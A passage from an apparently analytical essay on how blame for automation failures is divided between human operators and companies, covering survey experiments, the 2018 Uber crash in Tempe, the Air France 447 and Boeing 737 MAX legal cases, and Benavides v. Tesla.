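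Professionals may also hold their own colleagues responsible for what automation does. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) surveyed 34 people at one fire station in Himeji, Japan. They asked who would be most responsible if an autonomous ambulance crashed, and told respondents to assume that the crew did not need to touch the steering wheel or pedals. Twenty-one respondents chose the onboard crew over the manufacturer or the fire department for ordinary driving, and 19 did so for emergency driving. The 18 who chose the crew both times gave it about 85 per cent of the responsibility.

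This result is surprising for such a highly automated vehicle. Fire crews may see the safety of their ambulance as part of their job, whoever or whatever is driving. But the survey did not specify a particular crash or whether the crew could have intervened, so some respondents may have imagined a crew that could have stopped the ambulance. One respondent would refuse to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash.

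Surveys of doctors show less agreement. A review, *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* (2025), found no clear consensus about who should be legally responsible for errors made with AI. Data from Oman suggested sharing liability between doctors and manufacturers, while respondents to an international survey put it mainly on doctors. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025), one physician in psychiatry expected the doctor to be at fault in the end, because doctors are supposed to oversee the system.

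Following a machine's advice can also protect a doctor. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians judged the case of a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

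Americans rated the same nonstandard dose, with the same result, 5.2 when the AI had recommended it and 4.7 when the doctor had overruled the AI to give it. The difference was similar among German physicians but not significant among other German adults. An operator who follows the automation therefore does not always take the full blame for a bad outcome. Participants answered questions only about the doctor, so the results do not show whether they blamed the AI or its maker instead.

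### Why people might blame the operator

Several biases could make people too harsh on an operator. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision more harshly because it turned out badly. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable once people know about it. People may also find it easier to imagine a person acting differently than to imagine a machine doing so, and conclude that the person could have prevented the accident.

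None of these experiments tested outcome bias, which would require describing the same decision with and without an accident. Tacconelli and colleagues deliberately kept the harm to the patient constant. Nyilasy and colleagues compared a serious harm with a minor filing error and found that the employee's share of responsibility hardly changed. But their slider only divided responsibility between two parties, so it could not have shown whether participants judged both more harshly after the serious harm.

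A test of hindsight bias would ask some participants to estimate the danger before they learned of the crash. The nearest evidence comes from Awad and colleagues, whose participants rated the competence of the human and machine drivers before reading about the crash in one study and after reading about it in another. Ratings given after reading about it were lower, by about the same amount for both drivers. This is a rough comparison between different groups of people, but it suggests that knowing about a crash makes people think less of both drivers. This could explain why blame is harsh, but not why more of it goes to the human.

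Carro and Lagnado came closest to testing whether people blame whoever they can imagine acting differently. They asked how likely the loss would have been without the user or without the AI system. When the AI had chosen the hacking, participants thought removing the AI would have made more difference, which matched how they assigned blame. When the user had ordered the hacking, they thought removing either would have made about the same difference, yet they blamed the user almost twice as much. These ratings measure how likely participants thought another outcome was, not how easily they could imagine it. The idea that people blame whoever they can imagine acting differently also fits poorly with the study by Beckers and colleagues, in which participants who thought Robyn less able to avoid the crash blamed Robyn just as much.

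There is better evidence that people assign blame according to each party's role. In one of Nyilasy and colleagues' experiments, the person's share of responsibility was about 12 points larger with an AI partner, and differences in perceived autonomy accounted statistically for about 5 of those points. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so they may have adjusted their ratings to fit. How much of a mind the AI seemed to have did not explain the effect. Perceived competence does not explain Awad and Levine's result either, because participants thought the human and the machine equally competent.

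*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* also supports an explanation based on roles. Its 199 participants acted as mock jurors in cases involving generative AI. They judged whether each party (the victim, the company that deployed the AI and the person using it) had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. These answers predicted the order of blame well but the amounts poorly, since two parties with identical answers got shares within ten points of each other only 37 per cent of the time.

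### What the ratings suggest about juries, employers and the press

Most vignette studies let people blame the machine, but American juries cannot assign fault to an AI system, because it is not a legal person. In one study, mock jurors first divided fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system. About 36 per cent gave the AI some fault in at least one of the two cases they judged. The researchers then told all the jurors that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

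When jurors reassigned the AI's share of the fault, the user or the victim ended up with more than before in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. Jurors could have moved that whole share to the company. For example, a juror who had given the victim 10 per cent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15 could have raised the company's share to 55. Some jurors had just enlarged the remaining shares in proportion, but even allowing for that, 26 of 95 answers shifted extra fault to the user or the victim. A study in which people blame the machine may therefore underestimate how much blame its user would get from a jury.

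Real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and discuss the case with each other, while these participants read a paragraph and answered alone. Emotional details could make jurors harsher, and expert testimony about how badly people monitor automation could make them more lenient. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts in malpractice cases, so the physicians' ratings in Tacconelli and colleagues' study are more relevant there than the general public's.

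The studies are less informative about employers, because none asked managers whether they would discipline or dismiss an operator. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that they measured stated opinions, not sanctions. An employer may have detailed records of what the operator did, but may also have chosen the system and want to defend that choice.

Awad and Levine believe that press coverage of two fatal crashes supports their findings, though two crashes that fit the theory are weak support for it. They note that coverage of a 2016 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot focused on the driver and on a rumour, which turned out to be unsupported, that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, and that after an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the press focused on the safety driver's distraction.

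*Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* covers a larger sample, drawn from Chinese media reports from 2015 to 2025. The reports named distracted driving as a factor in 28.7 per cent of crashes involving cars with low-level automation and 9.8 per cent of other crashes. Journalists may look harder for a distracted driver when a car has automation, or drivers of such cars may be more distracted. To find out which, researchers would need to compare the news reports with police findings on the same crashes.

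## When an operator can fairly be blamed

Experiments can show how much people blame an operator, but whether that blame is unfair, or misattributed as Elish claims, depends on how much the operator deserves. Most philosophers start from two conditions for blame that go back to Aristotle. The control condition requires that the person could have prevented the harm, or made it less likely, by acting differently. The foresight condition requires that the person knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, that their conduct risked this kind of harm. A nurse who injects a drug that the factory mislabelled meets the control condition, because she could have chosen not to inject it. But few people would blame her, because she had no reason to suspect that the label was wrong.

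### The argument from limited control

The case for leniency applies these conditions to the job of supervising automation:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only to the extent that they could control and foresee it.
2. Supervising automation limits both control and foresight by design.
3. Therefore an operator who supervises automation deserves at most limited blame when it fails.

The claim about supervision is well supported. The automation does the steering or flying, and the operator often cannot tell what it is about to do. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report on the Uber crash in Tempe, cites research showing that people are worst at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. A more reliable machine can therefore make its supervisor less attentive. But supervisory jobs only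 tend to be like this. An operator with half an hour to deal with a slow leak may have plenty of control.

The claim that blame rises and falls with control is harder to accept. The factory guard who left his stop button before someone died on the conveyor belt is a counterexample. His blame depends on how hard it would have been for him to prevent the death. He has no excuse if he only had to stay and press the button, but he has a fairly good one if he had to pay constant attention throughout a double shift. Tying blame to difficulty makes the first premise more plausible, but the conclusion then no longer covers every operator, because some failures are easy to catch.

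### Earlier negligence and accepted duties

An operator's earlier choice may leave them helpless when the automation fails. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for blaming someone for a later harm on the basis of such a choice. Aristotle mentions laws that doubled the penalty for people who offended while drunk, because they could have stayed sober. Tracing justifies blame only if the earlier choice caused the helplessness and met the conditions of control and foresight. The operator must have been able to foresee that general kind of harm, though not necessarily the exact accident.

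A driver who starts a film before setting off has chosen to be less able to react, but one whose mind wanders after forty quiet minutes has not, and may have made no earlier decision that deserves blame. The flying pilot of Air France 447 had no practical training in flying by hand at high altitude. If a lack of skill explains what he did, the blame traces back to the airline and its regulator, which decided how he would be trained, rather than to him.

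Operators also accept their duties when they take the job. A captain gets authority and pay along with responsibility for the aircraft, and a safety driver knows that the job exists because the software makes mistakes. It is therefore reasonable to expect more of them than of a passenger. But agreeing to a task does not make a person capable of it. If Bainbridge was right about how badly people monitor automation, operators cannot be perfectly vigilant, even if their contracts require it. It is fair to hold them to the parts of the job that an ordinary person can do, such as staying sober and putting the phone away.

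Defenders of blame can also argue that an operator with limited control still has some control. An operator who had three seconds to act and needed only two could have prevented the harm, even if the engineers had three years to prevent it. How much time the operator had is a question of fact, and in the Tempe crash the car's records help answer it.

### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo sport utility vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An experimental driving system fitted by Uber was controlling the car, and Rafaela Vasquez, 44, sat in the driver's seat. The table shows how the system classified Herzberg in the last seconds before the crash, according to the NTSB.

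| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
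| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room to steer around it; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert to the driver and a plan to slow down gradually |

The system tracked Herzberg the whole time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time its classification of her changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

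When the system predicted a collision, avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. To prevent needless emergency stops, Uber had programmed the system to delay braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. No alert sounded when that second began. If the car could still avoid the collision afterwards, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed. Otherwise it would only slow gradually and alert the driver, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. Uber had also limited how quickly braking could increase. A rough calculation from these limits suggests that if the car had begun braking at once, it would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 miles an hour, instead of 39. The earlier misclassifications therefore probably mattered more than the one-second delay.

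The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies explained that the radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not give priority to one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars, worked with Volvo on the braking priority and left Volvo's system on.

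Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars. Until autumn 2017, this person rode with the driver and noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave that task to the driver, who recorded events on a tablet. The company said that the tablet had made the task simpler and that the change let it run more cars. The NTSB considered the second operator an extra pair of eyes and a reminder to the driver of her duties, although watching the road was not the second operator's main job.

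Vasquez had put a phone at the bottom of the centre console before the trip, and her personal phone streamed a television show from 9:16 until 9:59. She looked down towards the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer two-hundredths of a second before the car hit Herzberg.

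Her lawyers gave a different account (Billeaud, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*). They said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. Vasquez had told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet's records show no interaction at that time. No trial tested these accounts. In all of them she was looking away from the road, but if she was reading work messages, she could more fairly ask her employer to share the blame.

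The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing as a contributing factor. She crossed 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk, at a spot with signs against crossing, and methamphetamine had possibly impaired her judgement. But the brick paving on the median looked like a path, and the city replaced it with rocks after the crash.

### Control and foresight in the driver's seat

Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief said that it would have been hard for a person or a computer to avoid, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022). The dashboard video seemed to support her, because Herzberg appears out of the dark only about two seconds before the impact. But investigators who visited the road at the same hour could see much farther than the video suggested. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and the police concluded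 that an attentive driver could have stopped more than 42 feet short of her.

Vasquez therefore had enough control to prevent the death if she was watching. She could also foresee the danger. Uber's training used motorised dummies to prepare operators for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and she told investigators that she routinely encountered such pedestrians. Uber banned phone use in its test cars.

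By the time the operator looked up, it was too late, so blame for the death must rest on her decision to look away. According to the records, she started the show a few minutes before the car reached the public road, so fading attention during the drive cannot explain that choice. Overconfidence from more than 70 earlier loops of the same route might explain it. Nineteen minutes before the crash, she took the wheel three seconds after the system alerted her that it was disengaging. Even with a response that quick, an alert when the system first predicted the collision would have come too late.

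The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works, but still named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The website Visual Expert objects that this conclusion contradicts the NTSB's own analysis of how poorly people supervise automation. The contradiction is less clear to the extent that a common human failing can still cause a crash, and most people who monitor badly could still choose not to watch television. The criticism applies more strongly to the NTSB's decision to rank her failure above Uber's failings, which it listed as contributing factors. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, instead stressed the company's role, describing the collision as the last link in a long chain of its decisions.

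The substitution test also gives a mixed result. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, although it rarely checked its camera recordings. Vasquez was evidently not the only operator who glanced at a phone, but streaming a show may have been rarer. Flavio Beltran, whom Uber had dismissed for taking a photograph on the road, told Wired that Vasquez's conduct was far worse than his.

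Luck complicates the comparison, because Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road during her first loop that night, and nobody got hurt. Philosophers call this problem moral luck. Some hold that causing a death makes a careless person more blameworthy, while others think equally careless people deserve equal blame whatever happens next. On the second view, Vasquez deserved about as much blame as any operator who took the same risk and hit nobody. Uber retrained nine of the 18 operators it caught and dismissed the other nine.

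### What happened to Vasquez and to Uber

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash, and later with her parents and son. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Herzberg died, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. Polk (2019), the county attorney there, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons in her one-page letter. She sent the case back to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver could have seen.

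In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reported that she pleaded not guilty. According to Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020), street safety advocates objected that the prosecution left out her employer (Uber), the carmaker (Volvo) and the road's designers. Volvo seems the least to blame of these, since its own braking system would probably have saved Herzberg if it had been on, though Volvo had enabled Uber to switch it off.

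In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to Billeaud, the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. But after Uber removed the second operator, drivers also had to record events on the tablet, which meant looking away from the road. Vasquez, however, was not recording events before the crash. Her lawyer argued that with only one person in the car, a crash was just a matter of time.

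Uber had far more opportunity than Vasquez to prevent the death, and some of its staff saw the danger. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in its self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers urging them to put a second operator back in each car. He also wrote that a much smaller fleet would make an accident less likely. The table applies the two conditions to Vasquez, the company and the state.

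| Party | Ways to prevent the crash | Signs of the danger | Legal outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vasquez | Watch the road | Training with crossing pedestrians; a ban on phones | Three years' probation |
| Uber | Keep a second operator, check the recordings, leave Volvo's braking on | Repeated phone violations; Miller's email | Settlements with the family; no criminal charge |
| Arizona | Review safety plans before allowing tests | California's removal of Uber's test cars from its roads for lack of a permit | Dismissal of the daughter's negligence suit |

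### Whether blame is a fixed sum

People who think Vasquez carried more than her share of the blame may be assuming that blame has a fixed total, so that more for Uber means less for her. Nyilasy and colleagues' slider was based on the same assumption. Compensation does work this way. If a court awards a family a million dollars, the more one party pays, the less the others owe.

Moral blame is different because it isn't simply divided among the people at fault. Suppose two lifeguards on duty both fall asleep after a night of drinking, and a child drowns. Neither can halve their own blame by pointing at the other. If fifty lifeguards had been on duty, all hungover and asleep, each would still deserve far more than a fiftieth of the blame that a single lifeguard would.

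Uber's failings therefore lessen Vasquez's blame only if they made her duty harder to carry out or the danger harder to see. Removing the second operator did make her duty harder, because she spent hours alone on a repetitive route, and operators told Wired that their phones were harder to resist without a partner. The lack of checks probably also weakened the phone rule. Switching off Volvo's braking adds to Uber's blame, but it would excuse Vasquez only if she reasonably believed that the car would stop by itself. That is hard to argue, since Uber had taught operators about the system's limitations and told them to keep a foot above the brake.

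If blame is not a fixed sum, saying that Vasquez carried more than her share could mean that she suffered more than her conduct deserved, or that she got what she deserved while others at fault got less than they deserved. Three years of probation does not seem harsh for someone who spent a third of a drive looking away from the road. It is harder to justify the almost three years she spent facing a homicide charge, or the headlines and online comments that dwelt on an old conviction, her looks and her gender identity, which had nothing to do with how she supervised the car.

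Vasquez's stronger ground for complaint is how she was treated compared with Uber. Prosecutors charged nobody who had decided to remove the second operator or had failed to check the recordings. A month after Polk's letter became public, investors put a billion dollars into Uber's self-driving division. Vasquez could be guilty of endangerment and still fairly complain that prosecutors charged only her.

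Vasquez's case fits Elish's pattern only in part. In the criminal courts, blame did concentrate on her. But the NTSB devoted much of its report to Uber, Arizona suspended the company's tests, and the technology did not appear faultless. Vasquez had less control than an ordinary driver, but enough to have saved Herzberg.

### Responsibility gaps

With other machines, perhaps nobody deserves the blame. In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that this happens with machines that keep learning while in use. It is fair to hold a maker or operator responsible for a machine only if that person knows how it will behave and can control it. But a learning machine changes its behaviour in response to experience, so neither its programmers nor its operator can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept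 a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

The usual reply is that many people share control over a machine, and several of them typically have enough control to be responsible for something. They don't need to predict the exact failure to be responsible. A dog's owner can know that the dog bites without knowing which visitor it will bite. Uber's engineers could hardly have predicted that their software would switch between classifying Herzberg as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. But the NTSB held that anyone who tests experimental software on public roads must expect such errors and protect people against them.

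People had also made the choices that left the misclassification so dangerous. They had set the software to discard an object's history when its class changed and to wait a second before braking, and they had disabled Volvo's system. They changed all three after the crash. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

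This reply shows that people usually have some control, but not that one of them always did something wrong. Suppose a company keeps two alert operators in each car, leaves the independent braking on and tests its software carefully, and a fault that nobody could reasonably have found still kills someone. There may be nobody to blame, as when a healthy-looking tree falls on a passer-by, though the company could still owe the family compensation. A responsibility gap could also arise if a hundred engineers each made a small, excusable approximation and the approximations were harmful only in combination. Matthias's argument is therefore more convincing as a warning about some accidents than as a description of all accidents with learning machines. Tempe was not such an accident, because both the driver and the company had neglected precautions they knew about.

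### Explanations and excuses

Tracing an accident through the whole system may seem to excuse everyone involved. Vasquez, the driver, looked away because reliable automation makes people complacent, Uber relaxed its precautions because the tests were going well, and Arizona asked few questions because it wanted the business. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, used "automation complacency" to explain both Vasquez's inattention and Uber's removal of the second operator. If complacency excuses Vasquez, it apparently excuses the managers too.

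An explanation excuses people only if it shows that they lacked control or foresight, or that doing the right thing was unreasonably hard. Complacency is a better excuse for an operator alone at night than for a manager. An operator may not notice her own attention fading, whereas Uber's managers could discuss the change to a single operator for weeks, read decades of research on complacency and look up how many operators had broken the phone rule. Companies have less excuse for relying on one person's vigilance as complacency becomes better understood.

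Kroll and colleagues recommend that analysts generally assume operators act in good faith and make the best judgements they can with the information they have. This assumption is a useful starting point because it leads investigators to look for what the operator could not see. Evidence can still overturn it, as the phone records did in Tempe. They also warn that many approaches to AI safety push responsibility down to front-line developers and users. Correcting this does not require moving all the responsibility up to executives.

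Blaming the system can also hide individual responsibility. The NTSB attributed Uber's failings to its "inadequate safety culture", which describes a real problem but does not identify anyone who could have acted differently. Somebody at Uber approved the change to one operator per car. Judging that person by the standard that applies to Vasquez would require knowing what they knew about the phone violations and how hard it would have been to keep a second operator in each car.

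## How courts and statutes divide responsibility

After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged only the operator. But in May 2026 a French appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France over a crash whose pilots had failed to recognise a stall. Whether the law concentrates blame on operators depends on the country, on whether the case is criminal or civil, and on whom prosecutors and victims can pursue.

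US federal regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft, with no exception for automation. They give the pilot final authority over that operation and, in an emergency that needs immediate action, allow the pilot to depart from the flight rules as far as necessary. International rules also hold the pilot in command responsible, whether or not that pilot is handling the controls.

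The rule determines who is in command, not who made a mistake. A captain who goes to rest on a long flight, as the captain of Air France 447 did, normally remains in command while somebody else flies. The American rule also doesn't make the pilot liable for every accident. The FAA can use it to suspend a pilot's licence, but civil courts still ask whose negligence or defective product caused the harm. In November 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed on Ethiopian Airlines 302, and the families gave up their claims for punitive damages. Boeing did so even though the captain had been in command of the flight, and investigators later disagreed about how well he flew it. Elish is right that the rule gives people a ready reason to blame the pilot, but a court can still hold someone else responsible.

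### Air France 447 in the French courts

French prosecutors could not charge the pilots of Air France 447, who died in the crash, but they could charge the companies. French law makes companies easier to convict than individuals. An individual whose negligence contributed only indirectly to a death is guilty of manslaughter only if the fault was deliberate, or was serious and exposed others to a grave danger that the person must have known about. For a company, ordinary negligence is enough. Airbus could therefore be guilty of manslaughter because of an engineer's decision even if the engineer is not.

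The case changed direction three times, according to the chronology the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) published with its judgment. The investigating judges dismissed it on 29 August 2019, but a chamber of the appeal court sent both companies to trial in May 2021. The trial court acquitted them on 17 April 2023, and prosecutors appealed ten days later. The appeal court heard the case between September and November 2025, and on 21 May 2026 it convicted both companies of the involuntary manslaughter of everyone on board. It fined each company the maximum of €225,000, less than €1,000 per person killed.

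The trial court had also found some errors of "imprudence" by the companies in 2023, but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The two judgments therefore differed mainly on causation. The appeal court's summary, *Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris), lists six faults and explains how each contributed to the accident.

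| Company | Fault | Effect, according to the court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airbus | The fault screen showed no message explaining the origin of the failure | Such a message would have let the crew react correctly |
| Airbus | It had not introduced a stall-recovery procedure | The procedure would have let the crew react correctly, and experts thought the aircraft still recoverable at 35,000 feet |
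| Airbus | It kept rating the failure of the probes "major" and not "hazardous" | The regulator could not order changes to procedures and training, and the aircraft went on flying |
| Airbus | It did not properly inform the airlines | Airlines took essential decisions about training too late |
| Air France | Its training was missing or unsuitable | The crew could not respond to the situation they met |
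| Air France | It made poor use of its crews' reports of icing in 2008 and 2009 | Pilots did not get information they needed |

For every fault, the court found, in much the same words, that the negligence had contributed "indirectly, but certainly" to creating the situation that made the deaths possible. The court did not require the companies to have caused the crash directly or alone.

The court rejected the defence's argument that the pilots' faults alone had brought about the accident and so broken the chain of causes. It found that the file did not support this. That finding makes sense because almost all of the companies' faults concern how well they had prepared pilots for this failure, and a company that neglected to prepare pilots can hardly treat their unprepared reaction as an unrelated event. Thirteen earlier crews lost their airspeed readings and survived, which shows that the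 companies' negligence was not enough by itself to cause a crash, but it could still have helped to cause this one.

The court's claims about what would have saved the flight are less secure. A stall-recovery procedure helps only a crew who realise that they have stalled, and this crew never did. They also had a procedure for unreliable airspeed and did not use it. The court's point about the missing message is stronger. Both copilots had to work out the failure from a list of its side effects, and a plain statement of the cause might well have led them to the right procedure. The evidence establishes little more than that possibility, though, and the trial court had wanted more.

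The fault over the rating has a close parallel at Boeing, which also rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major". In both cases the manufacturer expected pilots to recognise the failure quickly, and the lower rating reduced the pressure to change anything. The French court blamed Airbus for the European regulator's inaction, but the regulator had reviewed the icing problem itself before deciding not to make airlines replace the probes. The regulator was not on trial, so the court could not assign it a share of the blame.

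Airbus and Air France said they would take the case to the Court of Cassation, which reviews points of law and does not retry the facts. The conviction is not final until that court decides. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus objected that the judgment contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the position prosecutors had taken at the first trial. Air France pointed out that its criminal liability "had previously been ruled out twice", as Claims Journal reported.

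### What a conviction after 17 years shows

News reports made the judgment sound broader than the court's list of faults, which supports only the conclusion that the pilots were not the sole cause. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quoted the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". If the judges did use those words, they may have meant that no other party shared the criminal responsibility, since nobody else was on trial. The words would contradict the flight recorder data if they were read as a finding that the pilots flew well.

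The French pilots' union, SNPL, had joined the case as a civil party. In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), it welcomed the ruling and said it had always thought it unacceptable to hold the pilots solely responsible for the outcome. The union has an obvious interest in saying so, but the court did reject the companies' argument that the pilots were the whole explanation. That is a real difficulty for any version of Elish's claim in which the law reliably protects the technology at the operator's expense.

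The delay supports Elish's argument. For most of those 17 years, the companies had no conviction against them and could point to a dismissal and then an acquittal. The pilots' errors had been in the headlines since 2012, and the pilots could not reply. A moral crumple zone that lasts until most readers have forgotten the accident has already given the manufacturer's reputation most of the protection it can. The A330 remained in service throughout, and a fine of €225,000 is trivial for Airbus.

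Official bodies did, however, fault others besides the pilots during those 17 years. The BEA criticised the industry and the regulator in 2012, and the trial court found in 2023 that the companies had been imprudent. It acquitted them because it was not certain enough about causation to convict, but the acquittal did not shift the blame to the pilots. Elish's article is also mainly about public perception, which a conviction may not change. The judgment is best seen as evidence that the legal process can eventually correct a one-sided account. That correction followed 228 deaths and required a union with lawyers and prosecutors willing to appeal, and none of these is likely to be present when the operator of a warehouse robot is blamed for an accident.

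### Boeing's agreements with American prosecutors

American prosecutors also pursued a manufacturer, but for deceiving its regulator, not for the deaths. In January 2021 they charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, alleging that two of its employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. The same day, they filed a deferred prosecution agreement to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept its promises. Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts charged. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit recounts this history in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026).

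The only individual to stand trial was Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, who had dealt with the FAA over pilot training. Prosecutors said he had learned that MCAS could act at lower speeds than the FAA had been told and had withheld this from the agency. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not kept him properly informed and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of wire fraud after deliberating for less than two hours.

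Forkner's case resembles a moral crumple zone but isn't one, because he was not an operator in the relevant sense. Many people contributed to Boeing's decisions about MCAS, and prosecutors tried one man whose job was to talk to the regulator. After his acquittal, the company's admission still stood, but no individual had been convicted. The acquittal does not show that he was blameless, since a jury must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt.

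The agreement with Boeing was due to expire on 7 January 2024. Two days earlier, a panel came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The families' lawyer wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that this exposed Boeing's failure to meet its safety obligations. In May 2024 prosecutors declared that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to build a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected that deal in December 2024. In May 2025 the two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement that included $1.1 billion in payments and promises of reform, and in November the judge dismissed the charge.

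On 31 March 2026, the appeal court refused the victims' families' request to undo the dismissal, holding that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately and that it had no power to review the merits of the decision. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reported in May that the court would not rehear the matter. *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026) reported that by September payments were about to begin from a $444.5 million fund for the estates of the 346 victims, which works out to about $1.3 million for each.

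The result is hard to place on a scale from blaming the operator to blaming the company. Boeing admitted more than Airbus and Air France did and paid far more in fines, but it has no conviction, while they have manslaughter convictions that are subject to appeal. The families in the Boeing case won a ruling from the trial judge that the people killed were victims of the fraud, which under the statute means that the crime had "directly and proximately harmed" them. An American court therefore connected the deception to the deaths, though nobody was ever sentenced for it.

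The charge also affected how judges described the crashes. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit wrote that they "were caused by pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes" to MCAS. This holds Boeing responsible for the pilots' ignorance but leaves out the false sensor reading and the design that relied on it. A lack of knowledge naturally looks like the cause in a case about what Boeing told the FAA. An engineer who read only the court's sentence might conclude that better manuals would have been enough to prevent the crashes.

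### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can assign the operator and the manufacturer each a percentage of the responsibility, which the criminal courts in these cases could not do. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within a lane and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

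The evidence against McGee was very strong. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's 45-mile-an-hour limit, and he told the emergency operator that he had not been looking. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), he agreed that watching for stop signs was his job and that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet. No one disputed that he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds.

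The evidence against Tesla concerned the three months before those five seconds. The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could turn it on elsewhere, including on the two-lane county road where McGee crashed. When a driver ignored enough warnings, the car shut Autopilot off for the rest of the trip, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts. He often pulled over, put the car into park and back into drive, and resumed Autopilot. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. In the final seconds the car detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but sounded no alert and did not brake.

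Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to end the case before trial. She threw out two of the four claims and let the claims about defective design and inadequate warnings go ahead. She wrote that McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, "particularly given McGee's testimony that he expected Autopilot to ..." (Stempel, 2025).

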